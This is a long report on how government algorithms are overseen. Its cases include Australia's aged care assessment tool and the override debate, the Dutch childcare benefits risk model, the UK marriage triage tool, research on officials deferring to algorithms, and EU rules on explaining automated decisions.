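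If assessors record different answers for the same person, the algorithm will give different results even though it applies the same rules to each set of answers. Standardising the calculation removes differences that arise after the form is complete, but not those that arise during the interview. It may also add a new source of difference, because an assessor who cannot change the result might be tempted to change an answer. Two assessors who agree about a person's needs could then produce different levels because one understands the scoring better.

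The answers also depend on what a person chooses to disclose, as Services Australia's reassessments of job seekers showed. An older person might tell one assessor about a fall and keep it from another.

The department could measure this by having two assessors separately interview the same few hundred people and putting both sets of answers through the algorithm. If the two resulting levels nearly always matched, the consistency argument would be much stronger. If they often differed, the ban on overrides would be preventing one source of variation while leaving a larger one in place. The department could also ask the assessors what level they would have chosen, to see whether human judgement varied more than the algorithm's results.

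### Errors that add up

Critics also question the accuracy of the results. An article in Aged Care Insite argues that each of the 11 validated tools has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the IAT combines them. It adds that no one has studied how well these assessments predict the services people later need, and that the algorithm may systematically give people less funding than experts would.

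If each tool gave the right result 95 per cent of the time, and errors in one were unrelated to errors in another, the chance that all 11 tools were right in an assessment that used them all would be about 57 per cent (0.95 to the power of 11). With four tools, it would be about 81 per cent.

These figures do not mean that 43 per cent of classifications would be wrong. Most assessments do not need every tool, an error that overstates someone's disability can offset one that understates it, and a small error matters only if it moves the person to a different level. Human assessors who used the same tools would start with the same errors.

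Errors in the same direction are more worrying because they add up. A proud man who plays down his difficulties will probably do so throughout the interview. An experienced assessor may notice the unopened mail and the empty fridge, and can reflect some of that in the answers. But if the form has no suitable question for what the assessor noticed, the assessor can no longer adjust the result to allow for it.

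The trial also produced little data from some tests. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants (under about 660 people) completed each of the two incontinence scales and the depression scale. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because most participants did not meet the criteria for those tests. But any pattern the department drew from those scales still rested on a much smaller sample than the 22,000 it usually cites. Few people took the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial either, and the department had to remind assessors to use them.

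Evidence of mistakes comes mostly from complaints. Ageing Australia, which represents aged care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers have a financial interest in higher classifications because the budgets pay for their services, and 150 is small compared with 200,000 assessments a year. But many people with a wrong result will not realise it or will not complain. The Nationals also pointed to a nearly six-fold rise in review requests within a year, although introducing a new program would probably have increased requests anyway.

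The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT among several features that may undermine the program's purpose of helping people stay at home. The others include long waits and the structure of co-payments, so the harm done by the algorithm is hard to isolate. In *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026), SBS News reported on a man who died after the system had rated him a low priority. His death does not prove that the rating was wrong, but it shows how serious the consequences of a wrong rating could be.

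### Changing the rule for one disease

In *Senate Speech*, Senator Paul Scarr raised the case of a person with motor neurone disease who had sought more support through the IAT, and said he was concerned that assessors could not override the result. The disease destroys the nerves that control the muscles, and a person who can walk may need a wheelchair within months. The department's description of the algorithm suggests how it can misjudge such cases. The first two layers measure a person's current abilities and the help they currently have, so someone who is declining fast may look much the same on these measures as someone who has been stable for years.

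In June 2026 the government responded with new rules that gave people with motor neurone disease priority access, according to *Integrated Assessment Tool*, Aged Care Insite's timeline of the controversy. When assessors have no discretion, the government deals with a hard case by changing the rules for everyone with the same diagnosis, and none of them has to persuade an assessor. But a person with a rarer disease that progresses just as quickly gets no priority until the government changes the rules again. An assessor with the power to override the result could help that person straight away.

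Overrides could also help the government improve its rules. The IAT already prompts assessors for a reason when they use the override function. If many of those reasons concerned fast-moving illnesses, the department would know what to change. By discouraging overrides for ongoing classifications, the department gave up a good source of evidence about where its algorithm fails.

### The bills and the new review

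In 2026 Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced a bill to bring back the override. The Greens and Pocock co-sponsored it. The bill would let a qualified assessor overturn the algorithm's result if they believed it had understated the person's needs or priority. The governing Labor Party opposed the bill, but it passed the Senate on 2 July 2026, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). Labor then moved to shut down debate, and the bill stalled.

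The bill lets assessors override the software only to increase a person's support. This protects people from losing support because an assessor thinks the software was too generous, but the government could reasonably object that overrides can then only raise costs and lengthen the queue for others. Requiring assessors to give reasons, and having a second clinician check a sample of overrides, would meet part of this objection.

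The government has since made some concessions to its critics. Around the time of the vote, Rae promised human oversight of contested results, though the opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee it (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). Ageing Australia welcomed a government plan to change the law so that a person could intervene in both classification and priority when a result was clearly incorrect. In October, the Ombudsman recommended that delegates be able to intervene on broader grounds. The department "noted" this, a term Australian agencies use when they neither accept nor reject a recommendation, and pointed to its own escalation process for complex cases.

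| Proposal | Grounds for changing a result | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Override bill | An assessor believes the tool has understated the person's needs or priority | Passed the Senate in July 2026, then stalled |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | The result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | Noted by the department |
| Government's review route | Exceptional circumstances | Expected to begin in January 2027 |

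The wording will matter in practice because someone whose result is one level too low has a clinically inappropriate classification, but their circumstances may be quite ordinary. If the algorithm makes the same mistake with thousands of people, none of them is exceptional. An override by the assessor or delegate would also correct the result before the person received it, whereas a review normally begins after the person has objected to a decision. People who are frail, confused or without family are the least likely to object.

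The Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* (2025) inquiry covers the whole program and was due to report on 24 November 2026. The government has also announced an independent review of the classification and priority algorithms, which it expects to publish and table in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The exceptional-circumstances route is due to start before then, so the government will probably have to decide how narrow to make it without knowing how often the algorithms are wrong.

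## Risk scores and the officials who act on them

The aged care rules prevent a delegate from changing the software's result. Most risk scores are not legally binding, so an official may disagree with them. But agencies often use a score earlier, to decide whose claims to check, so the software has selected the person before any official opens the file. The Dutch childcare benefits affair is the best-known example, although some of the worst treatment in it began with officials rather than a score.

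### Choosing whom to check

Agencies that pay benefits rarely have enough staff to check every claim. The law typically lets them ask any claimant for evidence but doesn't specify which claimants to ask, so agencies have discretion over whom they select. An agency can pick claims at random, follow up tips, check everyone in a certain category or rank claims by a score.

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims a month and can check 500. If it checks the 500 with the highest scores, no official has decided that any particular person needs checking, and nobody looks at the other 99,500. The selection depends on earlier decisions about what the software should predict, which past cases it should learn from and how many claims it should flag. The NSW Ombudsman regards design choices like these as public policy. Designers have to decide, for example, whether it is worse to flag a correct claim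 or to miss an incorrect one, and an agency that leaves this to a contractor may never learn that there was a choice.

Ranking claims for checks is still easier to defend than automating a penalty, because a check can end in the claimant's favour and picking claims at random would not involve individual consideration either. But this defence depends on checks doing little harm to people who have done nothing wrong and on officials starting them with an open mind, and neither could safely be assumed in the Netherlands.

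### How the Dutch tax office scored claims

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for childcare. The tax office pays it in advance, using the parents' own estimates of their income and childcare hours, and settles the amount later. Honest parents can therefore easily receive too much.

In 2013 the tax office introduced a "risk classification model", which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes as a system for scoring applications by their risk of inaccuracy. In outline, it worked like this:

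1. The model learned from past applications that officials had found to be correct or incorrect.
2. It gave each new application a score based on how closely it resembled the incorrect ones.
3. The applications with the highest scores went to an official for manual review.
4. The tax office could suspend a family's payments while it investigated.

The reviewing official knew that an application had scored highly, but the system did not show why, which made the review much harder to do well. If the official had known that the score reflected an unusual number of childcare hours, a timetable from the childminder might have resolved the question. Without a reason, the official did not know which document would clear the family, or whether the score was related to the claim itself.

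The score took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. According to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021), Amnesty found that this gave applicants without Dutch nationality higher scores. An official who knew this could have discounted the score, but the system did not show that nationality was a factor.

The model predicted inaccurate claims, which are much more common than fraudulent ones. A parent who misjudges next year's income submits an inaccurate claim without trying to deceive anyone. An official who takes a high score as a sign of dishonesty draws a conclusion the model was not designed to support.

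A system like this can reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose two groups submit 1,000 claims each, and 10 per cent of each group's claims contain errors. If a model flags 400 claims from the first group and 100 from the second, and is no better than chance within each group, officials will find about 40 errors in the first and 10 in the second. A new model trained on those 50 errors could treat membership of the first group as a warning sign, although both groups make mistakes equally often. An agency can avoid this by also checking a random sample of claims.

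### What the data protection authority found

The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated the tax office's use of nationality and objected to three practices in a 2020 report. The tax office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities long after it should have deleted them, used citizenship as a factor in the risk model, and used nationality when looking for organised fraud. In late 2021 the authority fined the tax office €2.75 million.

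The risk model and the manual searches for fraud affected different people, though news reports often merge the two. A parent with Dutch and Moroccan passports counted as Dutch in the risk model, so the citizenship factor did not raise that parent's score. The same parent could still attract attention from officials searching for fraud by hand. The tax office has admitted subjecting 11,000 families with dual nationality to special scrutiny, according to DutchNews.nl's *Good lawyers, jobs and their good names back* (2021).

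An algorithm seems to have been only one cause of the false accusations against tens of thousands of Dutch parents, although Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes them to it. A parliamentary committee found injustice going back to 2004, according to DutchNews.nl's *Ombudsmen* (2022), and the algorithm did not exist until nine years later.

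### The ombudsman and the 232 families

The case that first exposed the affair started with a suspicion of fraud at a childminding agency, not with a risk score. In September 2014 the tax office stopped paying childcare benefit to about 232 families who used the agency, according to the ministry's reply to the ombudsman (Belastingdienst (2017)). The tax office treated all of them as suspect because they had found a childminder through that agency.

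In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), which called the treatment of the families disproportionately harsh. The tax office had stopped the money before examining the individual claims. It asked parents for evidence without making clear what was missing from the papers they had already sent, and took far too long to decide their objections. Many families got into serious financial trouble while they waited.

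Van Zutphen recommended an apology and compensation, but the families waited more than two years before an advisory committee led by Piet Hein Donner, a former minister, also recommended compensation in November 2019.

An official who suspects a family because of its childminding agency is applying information about other people to that family, as is an official who relies on a risk score. Such information can be a reasonable ground for asking questions, but it is a poor ground for stopping payments before hearing the answers, whether the suspicion comes from a model or a colleague.

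### All or nothing

When the tax office found a fault in a claim, it could demand an amount far out of proportion to the fault. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax office generally concluded that they were entitled to no benefit for that year.

Suppose a family's childcare cost €10,000. The benefit covered 80 per cent, or €8,000, and the parents were supposed to pay the other €2,000 but can prove that they paid only €1,500. With a proportionate calculation, the tax office would recognise costs of €9,500, reduce the benefit to €7,600 and claim back €400. Under its own method, it would claim back all €8,000. Some families received bills of as much as €92,000.

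Under the statute on income-related benefits, a person who had received too much owed the whole amount to be recovered. The tax office took this to mean that it could not reduce the debt for any reason. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, agreed for years. On 23 October 2019 it changed its position, ruling that the tax office could base the benefit on the costs that parents had actually shown, and that it had to weigh the consequences for the family before recovering the money. Parliament had not changed the relevant provisions in the meantime.

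This complicates the advice to compare a program with the statute. A programmer who had coded full repayment in 2015 would have followed the wording as the tax office and the highest court then understood it, so a comparison would have found no error. The outcome could have revealed the problem, because when a rule turns a €400 shortfall into an €8,000 debt, someone should ask whether the legislature meant it to.

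*Unprecedented injustice*, the report of the 2020 parliamentary committee of the House of Representatives of the States General, records that staff at the Ministry of Social Affairs warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents. This was a year before the tax office stopped payments to the 232 families. Ministers and senior officials kept to the interpretation that the law left no choice, even after colleagues had described what it did to people.

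The committee concluded that the tax office had focused so much on efficiency and preventing fraud that it gave little or no consideration to individual situations. It also criticised the cabinet and parliament for what NL Times (2020) translated as an "iron-clad law". The cabinet resigned in January 2021. In 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry reported that those in power had been "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights" and warned that the same thing could happen again (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024).

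### Where compensation stands

The government received more than 69,000 applications for redress and had assessed them all by the end of 2025, according to a document from the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Every parent it recognised as a victim received at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400. The payments came to just over €1.7 billion, which implies that about 42,000 parents qualified.

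The flat minimum spared parents from having to prove each loss, but it made recognition as a victim very valuable. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 recipients had not been victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) says the newspaper relied on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. If the estimate is right, nearly half the payments went to the wrong people. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The ministry is not asking for the money back.

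Parents whose losses exceeded the standard payment can claim additional damages, and many are still waiting. The foundation handling much of this work completes about 300 claims a month. It would need to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of making everyone an offer by the end of 2027, as Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September. The Council of State accepted in June 2026 that the benefits agency had become gridlocked, but two lower courts have continued to impose penalty payments on it, according to Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026).

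Other families have gone to the civil courts. In 2023 a court in Almelo ruled that the state had acted unlawfully towards one from Nijverdal. In September 2026 an independent examination in that case attributed both the parents' and the children's psychological problems to the affair, and the family's lawyer called this finding a first (Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026)).

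On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one mother's children. The tax office had reclaimed large sums from her over eight years and deducted them from her other benefits, including those for rent and healthcare. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the court reasoned that the benefit rules protect the parent who applies, so breaking them does not by itself make the state liable to her children. But the Convention on the Rights of the Child requires officials to weigh a child's interests in every decision that affects the child. The court found that the state could have foreseen that the demands would leave this family in severe need, and that it had not given the children enough consideration.

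The court stressed that the case was exceptional and that the ruling does not make the state liable to every affected child. The court has not yet determined the damages, and it urged the parties to settle. On 3 December three members of parliament asked the government questions about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

### Sorting marriage notices in Britain

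The British Home Office uses a score to help decide which couples to investigate. When one or both partners are foreign nationals without settled status, the registrar may have to refer their notice of marriage to the Home Office, which looks for sham marriages entered into for immigration purposes. An investigation extends the couple's waiting period from 28 days to 70.

A "triage tool" rates the referrals, and those it rates red are candidates for investigation. According to the Legal Action Group, a British legal charity, another charity called the Public Law Project spent about three years finding out how the tool worked. The tool is a random forest, which builds many decision trees from different random samples of past cases and combines their predictions. It originally used eight criteria. The Home Office revealed two of them, the age difference between the partners and whether they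 had travelled together, and by early 2023 it had reduced the number to six without explaining which it had dropped. The Home Office also acknowledged a continuing concern about bias in the past cases used to train the model.

An internal equality assessment suggested that officials did not review every red case before an investigation began. The Home Office later said that manual review had been compulsory since at least the end of 2021.

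The Home Secretary may investigate a marriage only with reasonable grounds to suspect that it is a sham, so the official's review must establish whether those grounds exist. An official who knows only that a couple was rated red has no independent ground for suspicion, much like the Dutch official with an unexplained score. If the official reads the file and finds, for example, that the partners gave conflicting accounts of how they met, they can state a ground and the couple can answer it.

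### Do officials defer to algorithms?

It is easy to assume that officials simply do what the computer suggests. The experiments give a more mixed picture.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands. Participants had to decide which teacher's contract a school should not renew. They saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and other evidence that contradicted it. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904, found the same, but people were more likely to follow advice from either source when it matched an ethnic stereotype. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found no greater tendency to follow the algorithm and no effect of stereotypes. It ran shortly after the childcare affair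 made headlines, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that this had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

These results show that people treat an algorithm much as they treat an expert. People may well trust experts too much, so the results don't show that they scrutinise algorithms well.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, tested a mock predictive policing system on 124 Dutch police officers. The officers tended to follow its recommendations when these agreed with their own judgement. Adding an explanation did not make them trust it more. An official who shares the prejudices in the training data will see the system's output as confirmation, which is a different danger from blind obedience.

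A larger study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), was less reassuring. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their involvement did not prevent the discrimination. The participants worked in human resources and banking, not government, but officials face much the same task when they have to spot an unfair recommendation in a single case.

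Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. For randomly chosen arrested people, the judge received a risk assessment before deciding whether to require cash bail. The assessments did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions. An earlier analysis of the same trial had found that the assessments had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

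In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the effects of a technical fault at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and the fault made the system display some wrong scores. Staff did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where rejecting it required a supervisor's approval.

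The Allegheny result is the best evidence that human review can work, because it concerns officials doing their normal jobs. They could also check the score against the caller's account and the family's history, whereas the Dutch officials had less information. The difference between the studies is probably due more to what officials know about the case, and how difficult it is for them to disagree with the score, than to a general tendency to trust computers.

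Survey experiments leave out most of the personal risk and effort of challenging a system's output. The NSW Ombudsman pointed out that an agency official who accepts a wrong result is unlikely to be blamed, while one who wrongly overrules the system very likely will be. Questioning the output also takes time and may annoy managers who championed the system. The Ombudsman expected these pressures to build up, so that a process that was lawful when it began could gradually become a rubber stamp, a change that a single survey cannot detect.

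### Five tests of real review

Software can sometimes safely do part of the work. The NSW Ombudsman gives the example of a discretionary payment that depends on a person's age, address and need. A program can check age and address and remove ineligible applicants. It can also rank the remaining applicants by need, but the official must then form their own view of need and decide how much weight to give it.

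To judge whether an official is really doing this, the Ombudsman lists eight factors. Some, such as whether officials feel ownership of their decisions, are hard for an outsider to measure. Five tests drawn from the list are easier to apply:

| Test | Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Could the official have read the material? | Times at which files were opened and decided |
| Access | Can the official see the source documents as well as the score? | The screens and records available to the official |
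| Seniority | Would the agency trust this person with the decision if there were no software? | Grade, experience and training |
| Authority | Can the official reject the result without special difficulty? | Instructions, approval steps and performance targets |
| Rejections | Do officials actually reject results? | Rejection rates, with reasons |

The Federal Court of Australia has already used the first test in immigration cases, overturning decisions because the official had too little time to read the papers. The official in New South Wales who approved thousands of bank orders at once would also have struggled to pass that test.

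Time to review a risk score is of little use to officials who cannot find out what the score is based on. A Dutch official could have spent an hour on a high-scoring claim without discovering why the model had flagged it. Officials need the documents behind the score and enough information about the system to know what it leaves out, but they do not need to understand the mathematics.

An official's authority to disagree with a result depends partly on law, and an aged care delegate has no legal power to do so. Seniority also matters, because a junior employee may have the legal power to disagree but not the confidence to use it. So does office routine. If accepting a result takes one click and rejecting it takes a page of reasons and a manager's signature, busy officials will accept results they doubt. Asking for brief reasons for either decision would be fairer.

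Rejections are the most revealing evidence, but a rejection rate means little without knowing how many flags were wrong. Suppose officials reject 20 of 1,000 flags. They may have caught every error if only 20 flags were wrong, but they caught at most 7 per cent if an independent review of the same claims finds 300 wrong flags. A high rate can also be a bad sign, since officials may be rejecting correct flags out of habit or because they favour certain people.

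An agency could test a risk score by mixing randomly chosen claims into the officials' work without showing which ones the software had flagged. If officials find problems in the random claims almost as often as in the flagged ones, the score is not adding much. The agency could then randomly show the scores for some claims and hide them for others to see how much they change officials' decisions. These tests would take some staff time, but they would also provide the random sample needed to stop a model from learning its own bias.

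### Someone to blame

Critics of human review object that it merely supplies someone to blame. The agency keeps the savings from automation, while an official with little control over the system takes responsibility when it fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to supervise algorithms as the policies require. He adds that the official's presence can make a bad system look acceptable.

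The objection is right about reviews that fail the five tests. It would be unfair to discipline a Dutch official for trusting a score that the tax office had chosen not to explain. But the same tests also help assign responsibility. If, according to the records, an official had ten seconds for each file, the manager who set the workload is responsible. If the official had the documents, an hour and a clear right to disagree, and still approved an obvious mistake, it is reasonable to hold the official responsible.

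Human review also has a purpose unrelated to blame. Where the law gives an official discretion, the person affected is entitled to have someone consider their case. The Allegheny staff show that people with independent information can catch errors in a score, which benefits the families even if nobody is ever disciplined.

Green proposes that an agency should have to show that its staff can supervise an algorithm effectively before introducing it. This is demanding but practical for fraud checks, because an agency can test its officials on its many old files with known outcomes. If they cannot spot the errors even with enough time and information, their sign-off will not help, and the agency should drop the score or limit it to tasks where a mistake does little harm.

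Agencies can also reduce the pressure to agree with the software by counting how often officials accept a result that a reviewer or court later reverses. Most agencies already notice when an official wrongly overrules the software, which makes agreeing look like the safe choice.

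## Giving reasons when a decision cannot be traced

When an official decides a simple case alone, one sentence can often explain the decision. For example, a council officer might refuse a parking permit because the applicant lives two streets outside the permit zone. That reason justifies the refusal in terms the applicant can understand and dispute. If the officer is honest, it also describes how the officer reached the decision, and a reviewer can check it against the application and map on file.

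When software makes a decision, an agency may have an account of how the result came about, a justification for it, or records of it, without having all three. A printout of the program's code can be a full account, but it justifies nothing to someone who cannot read code. A clear letter can justify a refusal that was actually made for another reason. An agency can also keep complete records that only its own engineers can interpret. The NSW Ombudsman separates explanation, which helps the affected person understand a decision, from reviewability, which lets an outsider check it. It points out that officials do not give reasons by describing their brain chemistry, so a technical description of a program, however accurate, does not amount to reasons either.

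Officials can also misremember their motives or make them sound neater than they were. But an official who signs a statement of reasons vouches for it, and a tribunal can question the official about it.

Some decisions need very little explanation. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, Pasquale (2025) gives the example of a driver filmed passing a red light, where a short description of the scene is enough. He considers such cases fairly rare and thinks most official actions need a rationale when the agency takes them.

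### Where the trail breaks

A person may be unable to trace a decision if the agency does not mention that it used software. Someone who thinks an official weighed their case will argue about that official's judgement, when the fault may be a bad data match. An agency can fix this by adding a sentence about the software to the decision letter, as long as it keeps track of which decisions its software affects.

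Template letters are another common reason applicants cannot trace a decision. A standard paragraph about "income requirements" may apply to thousands of applicants without stating which income figure the agency used for each of them. Templates can also leave out part of the reason. If a program stops at the first condition an applicant fails, the letter will mention only that condition, and an applicant who fixes the problem may be refused again on a ground the first letter did not mention. The agency can add the missing facts to its letters if the system stores them and tests every condition.

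An agency's system often does not store the data it used to make a decision. Many databases overwrite old values, so a reviewer who opens the file six months later sees the person's current address and income, not the ones the program used. The program itself can also be lost if the agency installs a new version without archiving the old one. Better records would solve both problems, but only for future decisions. Storing the data is cheap, since a million decision records of five kilobytes each would take up about five gigabytes. Keeping old versions of a program in working order, with the data tables they relied on, costs more. Otherwise, staff have to reverse-engineer the system after a dispute begins, as DEWR's staff did.

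When a supplier claims secrecy, an agency can record what it sent to the supplier's program and what the program returned, but not how the program produced the result. Agencies can address this in the contract. The NSW Ombudsman advises them to make sure their contracts let them give source code and data to ombudsmen, courts and other reviewers. A confidentiality clause does not override a law that compels an agency to produce documents, but an agency cannot produce code it never obtained. It has far more power to negotiate access before it signs the contract than after a dispute begins.

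Records are least useful when a learned model has no readable rule. Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, described systems so complex that people cannot predict the outcome, "however well informed". An agency could save such a model and its inputs, rerun the case and get the same score without learning why the score was high. Some learned models are easier to explain, and a statistician could read the equations in the aged care "black box" if the department published them.

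### One refusal, with and without a record

Suppose a woman applies for a rent subsidy under a hypothetical statute. A tenant qualifies if her average weekly income over the previous 13 weeks was below a limit. The agency may also pay a tenant above the limit who would otherwise lose her home. On 3 March the agency writes to the woman that it has refused her application because her income is too high, and that she has 28 days to ask for a review.

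She knows she earns about $580 a week, but she cannot tell whether the limit is lower than she thought or the agency has the wrong figure for her income. If she requests a review, she can say only that the refusal seems wrong.

Now suppose that the agency also sends her a minimum decision record:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their source | Income of $8,346 over 13 weeks, or $642 a week, from 14 weekly payroll reports by her employer |
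| Rule version | Rent subsidy rules, version 4.2, with a limit of $600 a week |
| Output | Not eligible, 3 March, 10:14 |
| Responsible official | Name, position and delegation of the official who approved the refusal at 10:15 |
| Override and reason | None |

The applicant can find the first error herself, because there are 14 weekly reports for 13 weeks. Her payslips show that her employer reported a week's pay of $780 twice. Without the duplicate, her income was $7,566, or $582 a week, and she qualifies.

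A welfare lawyer might notice a second error. The legislature raised the limit to $650 in February, but the agency was still running version 4.2. The woman would have qualified under the new limit even with the inflated income.

The third error is legal. The official approved the refusal within about a minute, and the record contains nothing about whether she might lose her home. This gives a reviewer good grounds to ask whether the official considered the question, though it does not prove that the official ignored it. If the software filled in "hardship considered" by default, the entry would be less useful, because it would record something that may never have happened.

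| Error | Bare letter | Letter with the record |
|---|---|---|
| The employer reported one week's pay twice | The applicant may suspect a mistake but cannot locate it | The applicant can see it |
| The program used an old income limit | Hidden | Anyone who knows the current limit can see it |
| Nobody considered hardship | Hidden | A reviewer has reason to ask |
| The program counts income that the statute exempts | Hidden | Hidden, unless the agency kept the text of version 4.2 |
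| Other applicants suffered the same errors | Hidden | Hidden, unless someone searches many records |

If a machine-learning model had made the assessment, the record would show a model version, a score and a cut-off instead of an income limit. The applicant could still spot the duplicated pay, but a lawyer would have no rule to compare with the statute and might not be able to tell whether the duplicate had made any difference.

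Most applicants would not want a table like this, so the agency could put the income, its source and the limit in the letter and supply the rest on request.

### French and European rules on explanation

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a provision in a data protection bill that allowed public bodies to make some individual decisions by algorithm alone (decision 2018-765 DC). It did so on the basis that the public body must control the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm applied to them. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval therefore cannot be the sole basis for such a decision.

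This limit is narrower than a ban on machine learning, because a model that an agency trains, approves and then freezes does not revise its own rules while in use. The agency would still have to explain the model in detail, which may be impossible if the model is complex. The limit also applies only where the algorithm is the "sole" basis for a decision, so an agency could try to avoid it by adding an official. A court would then have to determine how much that official really decided.

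The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The court responsible for enforcing that finding then asked the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

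The Court of Justice ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither a concise nor an intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that a company might explain how far different data would have changed the result. In the rent example, the agency could tell the applicant that it would have approved her if her recorded income had been below $600 a week.

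The word "actually" mattered in this case because a company cannot meet the requirement with a plausible account of some other calculation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the customer's credit score was good, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal for poor credit. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the company's explanation must cover any discrepancy between the real profiling result and the one it gave her.

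The Court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National law may not contain a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This prevents suppliers from deciding for themselves what stays secret, but it depends on the authority having staff who can understand the information.

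The GDPR applies to public bodies as well as companies, but this right concerns decisions that software makes on its own. Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can ask for an explanation even if an official made the final decision, provided that the official relied on certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affected the person. These systems include those that assess eligibility for public benefits. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

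It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. The Act's general provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026. The law that postponed parts of the Act, in force since 27 July according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, did not expressly postpone Article 86. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But those sections contain the provision that makes a system high-risk. That provision applies to benefit systems and the Act's other listed uses from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. An agency could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, and that nobody can yet demand an explanation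 under Article 86.

That argument seems likely to succeed, which would make December 2027 the practical start date. The date may be later for older government systems, since FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, lists 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain high-risk AI that public authorities use. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Article 86 would not cover a European equivalent of the job seeker cancellations or most of the other systems that ombudsmen have criticised.

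### AI in the evaluation of EU grants

The EU's own institutions have a separate duty to give reasons, which helps people challenge decisions and courts review them. The law article *Reasoned A(I)dministration* calls this duty a useful starting point when those institutions rely on AI. A complaint from a Polish company exposed one of the gaps.

A company applied unsuccessfully for a grant from the EIC Accelerator, an EU programme for innovative firms, in a round that closed in November 2023. It suspected that the outside experts who evaluated its proposal had used AI. EISMEA, the agency that runs the programme, investigated and found that some of them had used AI to edit their reviews and research background information. *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA)*, the letter with which the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026, sets out the company's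 concerns that AI might have made the evaluation unfair and that the experts might have disclosed its business secrets by pasting them into a chatbot.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, declined to investigate the evaluation because EISMEA had explained it clearly and reasonably. She did investigate the rules on experts' use of AI and how openly EISMEA told applicants about it. The company therefore had an adequate explanation of why it lost, but a much weaker one of how the experts had produced their reviews. Anjinho asked to see EISMEA's exchanges with the experts about AI, which suggests that the agency had to ask them after the evaluation. She also asked whether experts had to disclose their use of AI, whether their contracts covered it, and whether EISMEA ever checked for it without first receiving a complaint.

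On 30 October 2026 the European Ombudswoman asked the European Commission to improve how it records the use of AI in evaluation. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation* (2026) describes this as a way to "further strengthen accountability and transparency".

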